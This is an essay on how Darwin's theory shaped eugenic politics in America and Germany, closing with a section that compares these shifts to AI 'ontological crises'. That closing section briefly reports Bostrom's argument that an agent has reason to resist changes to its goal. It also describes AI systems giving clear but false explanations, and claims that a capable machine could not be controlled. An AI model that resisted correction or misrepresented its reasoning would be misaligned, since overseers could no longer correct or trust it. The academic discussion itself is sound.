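If racial preference came first, the ranking of peoples should be older than the theory, and people should have kept it despite evidence against it. The ranking was certainly older, and the way progressives used the word "fit" suggests that they had not taken the ranking from Darwin. In Darwin's theory, the fittest are those who leave the most offspring in a given environment. Ross believed that southern and eastern Europeans, Jews and Asians were better adapted to industrial cities than Anglo-Saxons and would outbreed them, yet he still called them inferior. Leonard points out that eugenists judged fitness in advance and that their judgements matched existing prejudices fairly closely.

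Ross could have answered that cities rewarded the wrong qualities. That position is consistent, but it means his standard of quality did not come from natural selection.

Evidence against the ranking also made little difference. The anthropologist Franz Boas measured thousands of immigrants and their children for the Immigration Commission, which Congress set up in 1907. Many scientists classified races by the ratio of a skull's width to its length because they thought it was fixed. Boas found that American-born children differed from their parents and their European-born siblings, and concluded that human types were highly plastic. The commission still recommended limiting immigration by race.

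The journalist Ray Stannard Baker also continued to support segregation laws, although his own notebooks contradicted his case for them. If he had wanted only peace between the races, he should have changed his policy. Bannister attributes Baker's persistence to the reformers' image of unregulated society as a jungle.

If Bannister is right, a picture of the world did affect Baker, but reformers had drawn it to discredit their opponents. Yet fear of a jungle does not explain whom he chose to restrain. Baker could have asked the government to punish white mobs, and his choice of segregation is easier to understand if he already thought that black Americans should live apart.

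### Supporters who do not fit

White racial preference cannot explain the eugenic views of W. E. B. Du Bois, the black sociologist who edited the magazine of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). Du Bois spent his career fighting white supremacy, but in 1932 he complained in the *Birth Control Review* that the least fit black families were having the most children. Kelly Miller, a professor at Howard University, worried in 1917 that his colleagues had fewer children than the average African American. Paul (2016), in *Reflections on the Historiography of American Eugenics*, notes that historians now study African Americans as proponents of eugenics as well as its victims, and cites work on the NAACP's baby contests.

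Du Bois and Miller belonged to a small educated class and wanted more children like their own, as Galton did. For them, supporting eugenics was also a way to contest racial hierarchy, because a doctrine that ranked families within each race allowed a black professor to rank above a white tramp. Their support therefore fits an interest in professional standing much better than an interest in white dominance. It also suggests that people with opposed racial interests could sincerely share the same beliefs about heredity.

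Feminists used eugenics for other purposes. Charlotte Perkins Gilman, a writer on women and economics, wanted the state to certify men's biological fitness so that women could choose better husbands, and wanted trained women to take over raising children. Her scheme resembled Wallace's but added state certification. It would have given women more power, which Gilman already wanted for other reasons, so she may have been using eugenics to win support for that cause. If so, the existing interests that eugenics served were not always selfish or cruel.

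The sterilization laws did little to make the women they affected more independent. Women made up 62 per cent of the people sterilized in Virginia and 85 per cent in North Carolina, according to state figures compiled in *The Limits of Morality* (Toner, Schmutzler and colleagues, 2019).

How broad the eugenics movement looks depends partly on what historians count as eugenics. Paul explains that earlier scholars concentrated on sterilization and immigration laws and on a few geneticists, whereas later ones added birth control, baby contests and marriage counselling. The movement now looks broader partly because of new evidence and partly because historians use a wider definition. A single interest can hardly explain all these activities, but it might still explain a particular law.

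### The immigration act

The Immigration Act of 1924 gave each nationality a quota of 2 per cent of the number living in the United States in 1890, before most southern and eastern Europeans had arrived. Leonard reports that immigration from those regions, which had averaged 730,000 a year in the decade before the First World War, fell to about 20,000.

Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office, a research centre on Long Island, supplied Congress with evidence. He used the 1910 census to predict how many people of each nationality should be in state institutions, and compared his predictions with the actual numbers in January 1921. Recent immigrants exceeded their predicted number, which Laughlin attributed to "inborn socially inadequate qualities". But a nationality that had grown quickly after 1910 would have exceeded its predicted number even if its members were no more likely than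 anyone else to enter an institution, and poverty could account for much of the remaining excess.

Hansen and King (2001), in *Eugenic Ideas, Political Interests, and Policy Variance*, ask whether eugenic ideas affected policy. Support for immigration restriction had been growing since the 1880s, and eugenics gave Albert Johnson, who chaired the House immigration committee, a scientific justification for a policy that suited him politically. Eugenics also had distinguished supporters in Britain, but Labour and Catholic opposition made voluntary sterilization politically risky, and the proposal to legalize it failed. Hansen and King conclude that ideas become law when they serve politicians' interests. They add that the ideas still have an effect of their own, because restriction won more support when presented as science than it would have as prejudice.

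The comparison is imperfect because it sets an American immigration law against a British sterilization bill, and politicians may find it easier to exclude foreigners than to sterilize voters. Congress had already passed a literacy test for immigrants in 1917 and emergency quotas in 1921, and it would probably have restricted immigration further without Laughlin. Eugenics may have had more influence on which nationalities got the small quotas, and on whether members of Congress felt justified in voting for them.

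### Which states sterilized

Indiana passed the first sterilization law in 1907, and thirty-one other states had followed by 1937. Toner and colleagues tried to explain which states adopted these laws and when. They followed each of the forty-eight states from 1900 until it adopted a law or until 1940, for a total of 1,280 yearly observations. They then estimated how various conditions changed the chance of adoption in a given year.

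States with what political scientists call a moralistic culture, where people expect government to promote the common good, were over eleven times as likely to adopt a law as other states, though this estimate is very imprecise. Being in the South made no significant difference, and no Southern state had a law until Alabama adopted one in 1919. States were also less likely to act if their neighbours already had. Toner and colleagues had predicted the opposite but still interpreted the result as states learning from one another, an explanation that is hard to refute if learning can mean either copying neighbours or avoiding what they did.

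The data have errors too. Toner and colleagues count Pennsylvania, whose governor vetoed its 1905 bill, as having adopted a law, and leave out Connecticut, which passed one in 1909. The study includes only about 33 adoptions, so two mistakes could matter. The political scientist Daniel Elazar also published the classification of state cultures in 1966, long after states passed the laws. Still, the results count against the view that white supremacy alone drove sterilization, since the South should then have led.

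They fit better with the view that sterilization was a progressive cause. Law & Liberty's *Eugenics, American Progressivism, and the 'German Idea of the State'* quotes the historian Rudolph Vecoli, who found that in Wisconsin progressive groups promoted the law and a progressive legislature passed it. Elsewhere, the sponsors' party is a poor indicator of whether they were progressives. Republicans alone sponsored the laws in nineteen states and Democrats alone in ten, and both parties had progressive wings. Samuel Pennypacker, the Pennsylvania governor who vetoed the 1905 bill as cruelty to a helpless class, has been called a progressive. William Sproul sponsored that bill as a state senator but vetoed a similar one as governor in 1921.

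Occupation may have mattered more. At least twelve physicians sponsored successful sterilization bills in eleven states, and other doctors lobbied for them. This supports an explanation based on professional authority, but the authority of doctors, who would perform the operations, rather than that of economists.

### Holmes and *Buck v. Bell*

In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's plan to sterilize Carrie Buck, a young woman the state had classed as feeble-minded. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote the opinion, argued that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes", and concluded that "three generations of imbeciles are enough".

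Holmes reportedly first read Darwin in 1907, and his much older belief that judges should defer to legislatures could have led him to the same verdict. In 1905 he dissented when the Court struck down a limit on bakers' hours, objecting that the Constitution did not enact Spencer's *Social Statics*. But to defer to the legislature, he needed to say only that Virginia was allowed to sterilize Buck. He added his own judgement that it was "better for all the world" to prevent the unfit from having children. Even that judgement depended on a belief that feeble-mindedness runs in families, which a cattle breeder could have held without any theory of natural selection.

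After the decision, the average number of forced sterilizations per year rose from 230 to almost 2,300, according to American Heritage. Meanwhile, geneticists were leaving the movement. Herbert Jennings resigned from the American Eugenics Society in 1925, after telling Fisher that scientists did not belong in such societies, and Raymond Pearl attacked eugenics in a magazine two years later. Many geneticists who rejected the movement's science kept its ideal, and legislators may not have known about the dispute. But if the laws had depended on the state of genetics, they should have lost support in the 1930s.

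Paul explains that the Depression helped keep sterilization going, because states were short of money and an operation cost less than years in an institution. Even some eugenists who had doubted the value of sterilization came to appreciate the savings. She also cites evidence that some patients cooperated with their doctors in using the laws to get contraception they could not otherwise obtain.

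## German Darwinism from liberalism to race hygiene

Germany passed its sterilization law in 1933, twenty-six years after Indiana, and sterilized more than six times as many people under it as all the American states combined. The German government later had disabled people killed. Yet in the 1860s Darwin's loudest German admirers were democrats and socialists, who hoped his theory would help them against the churches and the aristocracy. There is some evidence that a change in German politics altered how people read Darwin, and some that reading Darwin altered their politics.

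### Against princes and priests

In the revolution of 1848, German liberals tried to unite their country and make it more democratic, but they failed. The princes who recovered power relied on the churches to justify it. In *Darwinismus als Politik*, Bayertz (1998) describes how some of the defeated middle class, with little hope of changing the government soon, attacked the religious worldview that supported it and looked to natural science for a replacement. Ludwig Büchner's materialist manifesto *Force and Matter* came out in 1855, so their programme was already several years old when the *Origin* reached them.

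Ernst Haeckel, the zoologist who later ranked the human races, showed how well the book suited this programme when he told a meeting of naturalists in Stettin in 1863 that progress was a law of nature, which neither the weapons of tyrants nor the curses of priests could suppress for long. Bayertz points out that Haeckel and Büchner said less about selection than about evolution, which they recast as steady progress towards perfection. This doctrine comforted people without power because it implied that their weakness was temporary. It also promised gradual change, so they could predict the end of the old order without joining the workers in another revolution.

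Bayertz concludes that such readers projected their existing beliefs into the theory, or at least used its ambiguities to confirm them, and the dates support him. But these men did not ignore the harsher side of Darwin. Büchner argued in 1869 that victims of the struggle in nature die quickly, whereas people suffer in the human struggle under institutions that other people have made and could improve. He wanted to equalise the means people compete with. Engels accused him of seeing only struggle in nature, but Büchner was hardly recommending it for society.

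The philosopher Friedrich Albert Lange took selection more seriously. In an 1865 book on the condition of the workers, he argued that nature scatters talent as wastefully as it scatters seeds. For every high position, in industry or in the army, there were many able candidates, and most of them never got the chance to prove themselves. Galton argued in the same year that able men rise whatever their background. Both writers believed in natural selection, but the theory did not settle whether the people at the top of society deserved to be there.

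Socialists were just as enthusiastic. Wilhelm Liebknecht, a friend of Marx, recalled that he and his comrades talked of nothing but Darwin for months. According to Paul, evolution was the most popular non-fiction subject among German workers, who found Darwin much more interesting than Marx. Some socialists deduced socialism directly from the theory, while Marx and others disliked its debt to Malthus and denied that biological laws applied to society. Nearly all still considered Darwin an ally. Darwin was puzzled, and in 1879 called the supposed connection between socialism and natural selection a "foolish idea".

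### Haeckel's aristocracy

Haeckel's popular books of the 1860s and 1870s mostly expressed liberal opinions. He mocked the nobility by pointing out that the early embryos of nobles look like those of commoners, and even those of dogs. He also opposed war because it killed the strongest and bravest young men.

In 1877 Haeckel quarrelled publicly with Rudolf Virchow, Germany's leading pathologist, over whether Darwinism led to socialism. Haeckel answered that if the theory had any political tendency, it "can only be aristocratic, certainly not democratic, and least of all socialist". He argued that everywhere in nature a small minority of the fittest survives while the great majority perishes. Darwin read the polemic in English and told Haeckel he agreed with all of it.

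Haeckel's views had changed less than the word "aristocratic" suggests. He meant an aristocracy of the fittest, a belief compatible with mocking the hereditary nobility. He had also complained in the 1860s that modern medicine kept diseased people alive to pass on their diseases. His liberal and harsh ideas were both present from early on, and the main change was in the opponent he used them against.

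Paul attributes the change of opponent to political events. Bismarck pleased liberals by uniting Germany in 1871 and then fighting the Catholic Church, but the merger of the two workers' parties in 1875 frightened liberals. Weiss (1987), in *Race Hygiene and National Efficiency*, adds that Haeckel wanted schools to teach evolution, which they were unlikely to do if the authorities thought it produced socialists. Most people in this history used the prestige of a theory to make a policy respectable. Haeckel was also using his opposition to socialism, a respectable opinion, to protect the theory of evolution, although nothing suggests that his opposition was insincere.

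By the 1890s Germans most often took Darwin to imply a struggle between nations or races, and wanted a strong state to win it and to reverse degeneration at home. Some of the science had also changed. Weismann had attacked Lamarckian inheritance, which many socialists had relied on, and his student Heinrich Ernst Ziegler used this argument in a book against August Bebel, the socialist leader. The new biology therefore gave readers a reason to move away from socialism, but no reason to prefer struggle between nations to struggle between individuals.

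### Krupp's prize

On 1 January 1900 Haeckel and two other professors announced an essay competition on what the theory of evolution could teach about domestic politics and legislation. Friedrich Alfred Krupp, owner of the largest armaments firm in Europe, anonymously donated the prize money of 30,000 marks, including 10,000 for the winner.

Krupp was an amateur marine biologist who had given 100,000 marks towards a laboratory in Naples. He had inherited a company that housed and insured its workers in return for absolute loyalty, and his father had their rubbish searched for socialist newspapers. Weiss and Paul both infer that Krupp wanted to show that evolution was no threat to the state. This is likely, but neither quotes a statement of his purpose.

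Besides answering the general question, each entrant had to take a side on the inheritance of acquired traits and judge Germany's political parties by how well they agreed with evolutionary theory. The judges included Ziegler, who did much of the administration, and the economist Johannes Conrad, who had belonged to the National Liberals, the party of big business. Weiss could not establish whether Krupp chose the judges himself, but thinks it very unlikely that Krupp would have paid for socialist ones.

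Sixty people entered, forty-four of them from Germany. The judges rejected fifteen essays for misunderstanding the question, being too short or expressing "very strange views". Ziegler later described the politics of the entries, as shown below.

| Political position | Number of entries |
|---|---|
| Some form of state socialism, in which a strong state regulates the economy | About a third |
| Close to the National Liberals or Free Conservatives | Several |
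| Marxist socialism | A few |
| Classical liberalism, like Spencer's | 1 |
| Anarchism | 1 |
| The Catholic Centre party | None |

Ziegler was surprised to find only one classical liberal among the entrants, because he thought liberalism fitted the theory of selection so easily. He attributed this to the demand at the time for more social legislation and a state strong enough to impose it. This is good evidence that politics influenced how the entrants interpreted Darwinism, because Ziegler was a convinced Darwinian who had read the essays, and he admitted that most entrants had passed over what he considered a natural conclusion in favour of a fashionable one.

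The entries are a poor sample of German opinion, though, because Haeckel's name was on the announcement, and a socialist who knew of his quarrel with Virchow might reasonably have decided not to enter. The competition is better evidence of how money can select among interpretations, and is the nearest thing in this history to the mill owners' printing bills. A rich man funded it, judges unfriendly to socialism chose the winners, and a respected scientific publisher issued seven of the prize essays and three further works over fifteen years. *Biologische Ethik und Politik*, an article in the magazine *Die Grenzboten*, reported that the donor had increased the money because so many people had entered, and that the judges had awarded eight prizes.

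### The physician who won

The first prize went to Wilhelm Schallmayer, a Munich physician, whose book became the standard German textbook of eugenics. Krupp's money made him famous, but he had developed his ideas earlier. In 1891 he had published a little-noticed pamphlet proposing that every German carry a health passport listing hereditary diseases, which the state would use to forbid unsuitable marriages. He thought that if the state barred one or two per cent of adults in each generation from marrying, most hereditary defects would eventually disappear.

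Schallmayer still believed in the inheritance of acquired traits when he wrote the pamphlet. By 1900 he had adopted Weismann's theory of heredity but still wanted much the same policy. Weiss observes that Schallmayer had too little training in biology to judge between the theories, and thinks he chose Weismann's largely because it suited his purpose. He had not contradicted himself, since a Lamarckian could also support selective marriage, but his case for eugenics evidently did not depend on which theory was right.

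He also had a professional interest. Physicians would have filled in the passports, compiled the statistics and advised on who could marry, and he wanted the state to employ all of them. Growing competition and the new health insurance funds were then threatening doctors' incomes. But most of his colleagues wanted to keep their private practices, so he was not simply repeating his profession's demands.

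Schallmayer's ethics are harder to explain by existing interests. Weismann had argued in 1882 that natural selection fits the length of an animal's life to the needs of its species, and that an individual that has reproduced is of no further value to the species. Schallmayer drew on this argument to reject the idea that governments should aim at the happiness of people now alive. He wanted a "generative ethics" that put the hereditary quality of future generations first. Weismann's theory does seem to have affected Schallmayer's view of the purpose of human life.

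But Weismann's argument was about species, and Schallmayer applied it to the state, a step that nothing in the biology of lifespan justifies. He wrote that the highest aim of domestic politics was the power a nation needed in the international struggle for survival. He also treated the population as a resource to be managed, a habit Weiss traces to industrial capitalism and to German traditions of state administration, some of them much older than Darwin. Biology may have persuaded Schallmayer that individuals should give way to something larger, but he chose the state because of the politics of his time.

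Krupp's money had favoured a reading of Darwinism that was safe for the state, but the result was not a defence of employers, and Krupp would have disliked some of the work he had funded. Schallmayer admired Bellamy's socialist utopia *Looking Backward*, rejected theories of Aryan supremacy, and held up China, with its large families and respect for talent, as an example to Germany.

### Sterilization and killing

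"Race hygiene", the usual German name for eugenics, did not originally mean breeding Aryans. According to Paul, technocrats first led the Society for Racial Hygiene and struggled with members who believed in Nordic superiority. By the 1920s the Nordic supremacists were winning. Germany had lost the First World War and was in economic crisis, and eugenists became obsessed with the cost of keeping disabled people in hospitals and asylums.

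In 1933 the new Nazi government passed the Law for the Prevention of Genetically Diseased Offspring, which provided for the sterilization of people with a wide range of supposedly hereditary conditions, whether they lived at home or in institutions. Later, under Aktion T-4 and its successor programmes, staff killed up to 200,000 mentally and physically disabled people in institutions by gas, starvation or injection. Officials called this euthanasia, and some families tacitly consented.

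Supporters of these policies used Darwinian terms such as "selection" and "counterselection", but they also made an economic argument by calling the victims "useless eaters". Paul writes that Germany was the only country where people widely took Darwin to justify exterminating those they considered unfit. Americans and Scandinavians knew the same biological theories and had their own sterilization laws, but they had no comparable programme of killing. Darwinism therefore cannot explain the killing by itself, though it could have been one of several causes.

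### Weikart's argument

The historian Richard Weikart makes the best-known case that it was. In outline, he argues:

1. Darwinism encouraged a materialist view of human beings, which undermined the Jewish and Christian belief that every human life is sacred.
2. Once educated Germans had given up that belief, they could think of killing the unfit as a reasonable policy.
3. The Nazis drew on this way of thinking, so Darwinism and eugenics helped prepare the way for their policies of war and extermination.

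Weikart is a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which campaigns against Darwinian evolution and helped to fund his research. This is a reason to check his evidence, but it does not show that he is wrong. He claims less than the title of his book, *From Darwin to Hitler*, implies. He accepts that the route from Darwin to Hitler was indirect, and Larry Arnhart, a political scientist who has debated the book with him, reports that he has admitted he cannot show a direct link between the two men.

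Robert Richards, a historian of science, attacks Weikart's first premise in *Was Hitler a Darwinian?*, an essay he published online with the biologist David Sloan Wilson, who wrote the introduction. Richards points out that Darwin still believed in God when he published the *Origin*, and that Haeckel denied being a materialist and in 1892 credited Christian ethics with the greater part of what was best in modern culture. These corrections are fair, but they concern what Darwin and Haeckel believed, whereas Weikart's premise is about their effect on readers. Schallmayer's view that the new biology had made Christian morality obsolete gives the premise some support, even if materialism had little to do with it.

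The second premise has a large gap. Schallmayer would have stopped many people from marrying, but he also wrote in 1899 that the state had an economic and ethical interest in relieving its citizens' pain and prolonging their lives. Something more had to happen before officials organised killing, and Germany went through defeat, poverty and dictatorship in between. Reviewers of Weikart's book made this their main complaint. Nils Roll-Hansen called the book selective and said it left out political, social and economic causes. Helmut Walser Smith objected that nationalism and antisemitism appear only briefly. Zimmerman pointed out that Weikart had grouped German anthropologists with the Darwinists because they supported empire and racial ranking, although they had opposed Darwin's theory before 1900.

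### Hitler's reading of nature

Richards concentrates on the third premise. He argues that a Darwinian must believe that races form a hierarchy, that human beings descend from ape-like ancestors, and that natural selection is the main cause of such changes. Hitler held the first belief, but so did many people before Darwin. In a conversation that a stenographer recorded in January 1942, Hitler doubted the second, saying he saw no sign in nature of a leap as large as the one from ape to man. In *Mein Kampf* he wrote that a fox is always a fox and a tiger always a tiger. He wanted to keep an ancient race pure and did not expect it to evolve into something better.

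Richards thinks Hitler took much of this from Houston Stewart Chamberlain, an English-born admirer of Wagner who had settled in Germany. Chamberlain wrote of a life-and-death struggle between Aryans and Jews, yet he rejected evolution altogether. He is the only writer with any scientific standing whom Hitler named in *Mein Kampf*. Hitler credited his antisemitism to two Viennese politicians, Karl Lueger and Georg Schönerer. He was an unreliable witness about himself, but Richard Evans and Hitler's biographer Ian Kershaw both accept this part of his account.

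Weikart replies that the 1942 remark was untypical. He cites a 1933 speech at Nuremberg where Hitler said that the gap between the highest and lowest human races was greater than that between the lowest humans and the highest apes. Richards calls this an old prejudice and compares it to a passage in Gobineau. Haeckel is a closer match. He wrote in his popular history of creation that any sharp line should be drawn between the most civilised people and the "rawest", putting the "rawest" on the side of the animals. Hitler could have picked up a Darwinist's comparison without accepting that humans descend from apes, so the speech is better evidence for Weikart's view of where some of Hitler's rhetoric came from than for his view of what Hitler believed.

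Weikart and Richards also disagree about how to translate the German word *Entwicklung*. Weikart often translates it as "evolution", but Richards objects that it normally means "development", as it does when Hitler writes about industry. Richards has the stronger case on the evidence he gives.

Richards is less convincing about struggle. Some form of the word appears 266 times in the first 300 pages of *Mein Kampf*, but the phrase "struggle for existence", or something close to it, appears only twice. In both places Hitler was arguing that Germany needed more land. If Germans limited their families instead, he wrote, they would preserve even the weak, whereas the natural struggle leaves only the strongest and healthiest alive. Richards admits that this sounds Darwinian, but answers that someone who denies that species change cannot really mean natural selection, and that by Darwin's logic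 new land would make life easier for the weak.

The first answer is too strict, though Hitler's biology may have been muddled. A farmer who kills his feeblest lambs believes in selection without expecting his sheep to become a new species. Race hygienists who only wanted to stop a population from degenerating likewise needed to believe only in selection. Richards himself lists six features that historians usually associate with social Darwinism, and finds that Hitler fits all six and Darwin only four.

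His case is therefore strong on Hitler's hatred of Jews, which had older and more immediate sources than the *Origin*. Haeckel, for example, called educated Jews important to German culture, though he approved of keeping out Jewish immigrants from the Slavic countries. The case is much weaker on the sterilization and killing of disabled people, because doctors and officials could have learned about selection from books like Schallmayer's even if Hitler had read nothing.

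### What the words did

During the First World War, the American biologist Vernon Kellogg worked for a neutral relief commission and was attached to German army headquarters in France and Belgium. He talked with the officers there and published his impressions in 1917. Paul quotes Kellogg's report that natural selection through violent struggle was "the gospel of the German intellectuals". According to Kellogg, they believed that the struggle between human groups must go on because it was a law of nature, and should go on because it would save the species.

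The second half of that creed is a value judgement, which the officers seem to have based on the first half. But Kellogg met them after the war had begun, when they had good reason to want to justify it. He was also a biologist, and so more likely than most to hear biological arguments and remember them. Many British Darwinians drew the opposite conclusion from the same war, that it was killing the fittest young men and harming the race. Darwinism did not make the officers militarists, though it may have made them more comfortable with their militarism.

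Evans claims that Darwinian language helped people accept Nazi policies. He thinks it had become "an almost automatic way of thinking about society" for those who used it. If he is right, it matters little whether Hitler believed in evolution. A doctor who had spent years describing patients as unfit would have found it easier to sign a sterilization form than one who still thought of them as unlucky. This is similar to Skinner's argument that even hypocritical politicians had to keep within the principles they professed, except that Darwinian language seems to have removed a restraint.

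Writers also used Darwinian phrases to express hatreds that owed nothing to biology. Richards names Wilhelm Marr, who founded a League of Antisemitism, among the men who prepared the way for Hitler without any concern for Darwin's theory. Yet in 1879 Marr was already writing of a "struggle for existence" between Jews and Germans.

Evans's claim is plausible but difficult to prove, because people who were already willing to carry out the policies may have adopted the language because it was official. To separate the two explanations, a historian would need to compare officials who did the same work but habitually talked about it differently, and few records would make that possible.

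Paul reports that in 1935 the Nazis ordered libraries to remove the works of nearly all the older popular Darwinists, including Haeckel. Richards quotes what appears to be the same order and attributes it to the authorities in Saxony. It banned Jewish authors of every kind, "traitors" such as Einstein, and books that spread the superficial enlightenment of "a primitive Darwinism and monism". Monism was Haeckel's philosophy that mind and matter are one. Richards takes the order as evidence that the party rejected Darwin's theory. He adds that an official of the party's race policy department denied in 1937 that Haeckel's materialism had anything to do with National Socialism, and that the biologist Konrad Lorenz complained in 1940 that many schoolteachers still rejected evolution.

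Paul thinks the books were unwelcome because people still associated them with progressive causes, especially opposition to war. Her explanation fits the timing better. The sterilization law was two years old in 1935, and the regime went on enforcing it and talking about selection even as it got rid of the books. Their readers might have remembered that Haeckel's Monist League was pacifist.

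## What the episode can show about values when a picture of the world changes

Historians ask how Darwinism affected Galton or German doctors because they want to explain eugenics. Some artificial intelligence researchers ask because they want to know, more generally, what happens to a mind's goals when its picture of the world changes.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) explains that programmers state a machine's goal in terms of the things in its ontology, and that if the machine later replaces that ontology, the new one may not contain those things. He imagines a machine that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its ontology defines by the movement of atoms. If the machine then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer use its goal to determine which states to prefer.

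Programmers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the machine's sensor readings, which stay the same when its ontology changes. De Blanc rejects that solution because the people who build a machine care about the world, and the readings are only a proxy for it. Similarly, a ratepayer who wanted only to avoid seeing beggars could have read Darwin without having to redefine that goal.

### Carrying a goal over

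De Blanc's procedure translates from the new ontology back into the old one. The old ontology, O₀, and the new one, O₁, each have a finite number of possible states, and the utility function U gives a value to every state in O₀. The procedure uses a map φ from O₁ to O₀ that matches each new state with the old states it most resembles, with probabilities where the match is uncertain. The value of a new state is the value of its match, written U∘φ.

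To choose φ, de Blanc also needs a map in the other direction, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse. For each action, a matrix T describes where the action leads, and another matrix, A, describes what the agent would see in each state. With good maps, either ontology can do the other's work. Someone could translate a new state into the old ontology, predict the result of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same answer as by predicting it directly. The procedure therefore makes this total as small as possible:

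Σ [ D(T₁ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀φ) + D(T₀ ‖ φT₁φ⁻¹) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The sum runs over the agent's possible actions, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. (The last two terms follow de Blanc's description in words, because the matrices in his printed formula do not have matching dimensions.)

His example is an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc ran a search program ten times, and the first three columns below show the results from the best map it found. The last column shows the results of applying the same map to a goal he did not consider.

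| New place | Old place it matches | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third place from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted the right end still wants it, as most people would expect. The other goal is more troublesome. In the old corridor, the third place from the left was also the second from the right, so nobody had to say which description mattered. In the new corridor these are different places, and the map moves the goal to the second from the right. An agent that cared about its distance from the left end would then have a new goal.

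"The good of the nation" could divide into separate aims in the same way. As long as people assumed that feeding the poor was good for both the living and their descendants, they did not have to say which of the two they cared about. Galton and Schallmayer believed these aims conflicted, and gave great weight to the descendants. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes a modern example, an AI system whose trainers want it to be "transparent", by which they mean that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Once a system can invent clear but false explanations, being clear is no longer the same as being honest. The paper argues that this differs from an ordinary change in a system's data, which retraining could in principle correct.

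Other goals may carry over more safely. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent can be sure that its concept has a translation in another agent's model. They assume that both agents make the same predictions about some observable things but explain them by different hidden variables, and that each agent's variable accounts for everything those things have in common. The first agent can then be sure of a translation if and only if each observable thing reveals its concept by itself. Temperature is a standard example, because any portion of a gas in equilibrium shows the temperature of the whole. De Blanc's machine could therefore keep its goal if quantum physics made the same predictions about those portions.

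Race would have done badly on this test. For race to pass, any one skull from a region would have to be enough to identify the race of the people there, but Hodgkin found more variety within one locality than between distant peoples. The theorem has little bearing on Darwin's readers, however, because his theory and the belief in separate creation made some different predictions. It also concerns only whether a concept survives, and someone can still understand what "hungry" means after they stop caring about hunger.

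De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and admits it would be impractical for large ontologies. He ends by observing that humans go through ontological crises too, and that anyone who wants to build machines to serve human values might benefit from learning how people reinterpret those values.

### What people do instead

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) imagines a household robot that collects loose change and whose model of the world consists of everyday objects. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The new model contains particles but no coins, so the robot's program crashes. Dai argues that people have mostly put off dealing with the same kind of problem.

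People have learned the same physics without crashing. Dai thinks this is because they still use an everyday model of themselves, other people and lifeless matter, and their values apply to that model. They borrow formulas from physics when they need them, and never have to decide which movements of particles count as pain. Dai calls this "rather clever" but doubts it would still work if people could copy or merge their minds.

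Graham Wallas's clergyman, who thought that Darwin's view of human evolution made little difference, fits this description well. By Dai's standard, the theory was barely a crisis, because the hungry widow still existed in the world it described. Dai thinks the same of losing faith in God, because a world of gods, people and matter is not very different from a world of people and matter. LessWrong, the online forum where the essay appeared, gives loss of faith as a clear example of an ontological crisis. One reader objected that if a believer had ranked avoiding God's displeasure above everything else, then after losing his faith he would base all his choices on things he used to ignore. But believers often break what they take to be God's commands, so few seem to rank their values that strictly.

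Darwin's theory could have caused a crisis for someone whose values depended on the soul. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, 2014) describes a machine whose goal is to get as many souls as possible into heaven. It begins by increasing church attendance and then discovers that souls do not exist. A German who thought a disabled child's life was sacred because the child had a soul would have been in much the same position if Darwinism had made him a materialist, as Weikart's argument supposes. Someone who simply loved the child would not have faced this problem, because his love did not depend on the child having a soul.

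A participant in another online discussion imagined people who justify almost everything they do by saying that it makes their ancestors happy, and who believe that the ancestors are still around to be pleased. If they stopped believing this, they might respond in any of these ways:

1. They might give up the values that depended on the ancestors and keep only the others.
2. They might value all the same things, but no longer for the ancestors' sake.
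3. They might keep the idea of pleasing the ancestors in a more abstract form that does not require spirits.
4. They might keep most of their values but change those that the belief had distorted.

Darwin's treatment of sympathy resembles the second response, since he explained sympathy as a product of selection and still called it noble. Galton's "higher conception of patriotism" is closer to the third, because he kept an old ideal and applied it to people not yet born. But when he treated some scruples as leftovers from savage life, he made the kind of correction described in the fourth. Schallmayer, who thought biology had made Christian morality obsolete, came nearest to the first.

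The participant also allowed for rationalization, remarking that ancestor worship might be only "a pleasant justification for what you already think is valuable". This makes the second response hard to interpret. A family that stops believing in spirits but keeps tending its graves may have found a new reason for the custom, or the spirits may never have been the real reason.

### Does a mind that understands more want different things?

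In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named and defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on an island could have far more of this skill than any human. Bostrom finds support in David Hume's view that beliefs do not motivate anyone without a desire, though he says the thesis does not require it.

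The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it does not predict which goals a mind will keep as it learns. Bostrom argues separately that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its present goal, because it is more likely to achieve that goal if it still has it later. In a footnote that cites de Blanc, he allows that an agent might restate its goal to fit a new ontology. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes from the thesis only that making a system very capable does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or anything else in particular.

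Several critics think that greater understanding would change a mind's goals. Tegmark argues that a mind with a better model of reality may discover that its old goals were misguided or meaningless, and points out that people often change their goals as they learn. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), Wolfhart Totschnig discusses a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips, a standard example in this debate. If the machine used up all the paper in the world, it would have to decide whether an object that can never hold paper still counts as a paper clip, and its answer would depend on how it understood the world. Totschnig also thinks that a general intelligence would ask whether its goal was worth pursuing. He concludes that people need not fear such a machine but could not hope to control it either.

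Gillis, in *The Orthogonality Thesis Ontological Crises*, argues that any machine capable of pioneering science would have to be open to changes in its values. He thinks this rules out the paper-clip maker but leaves many other dangerous machines possible. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paper-clip scenario highly unrealistic because it completely separates intelligence from values. *Against Coercion* (2026) says there is a decent chance that an AI would discover and adopt objective moral values, if there are any.

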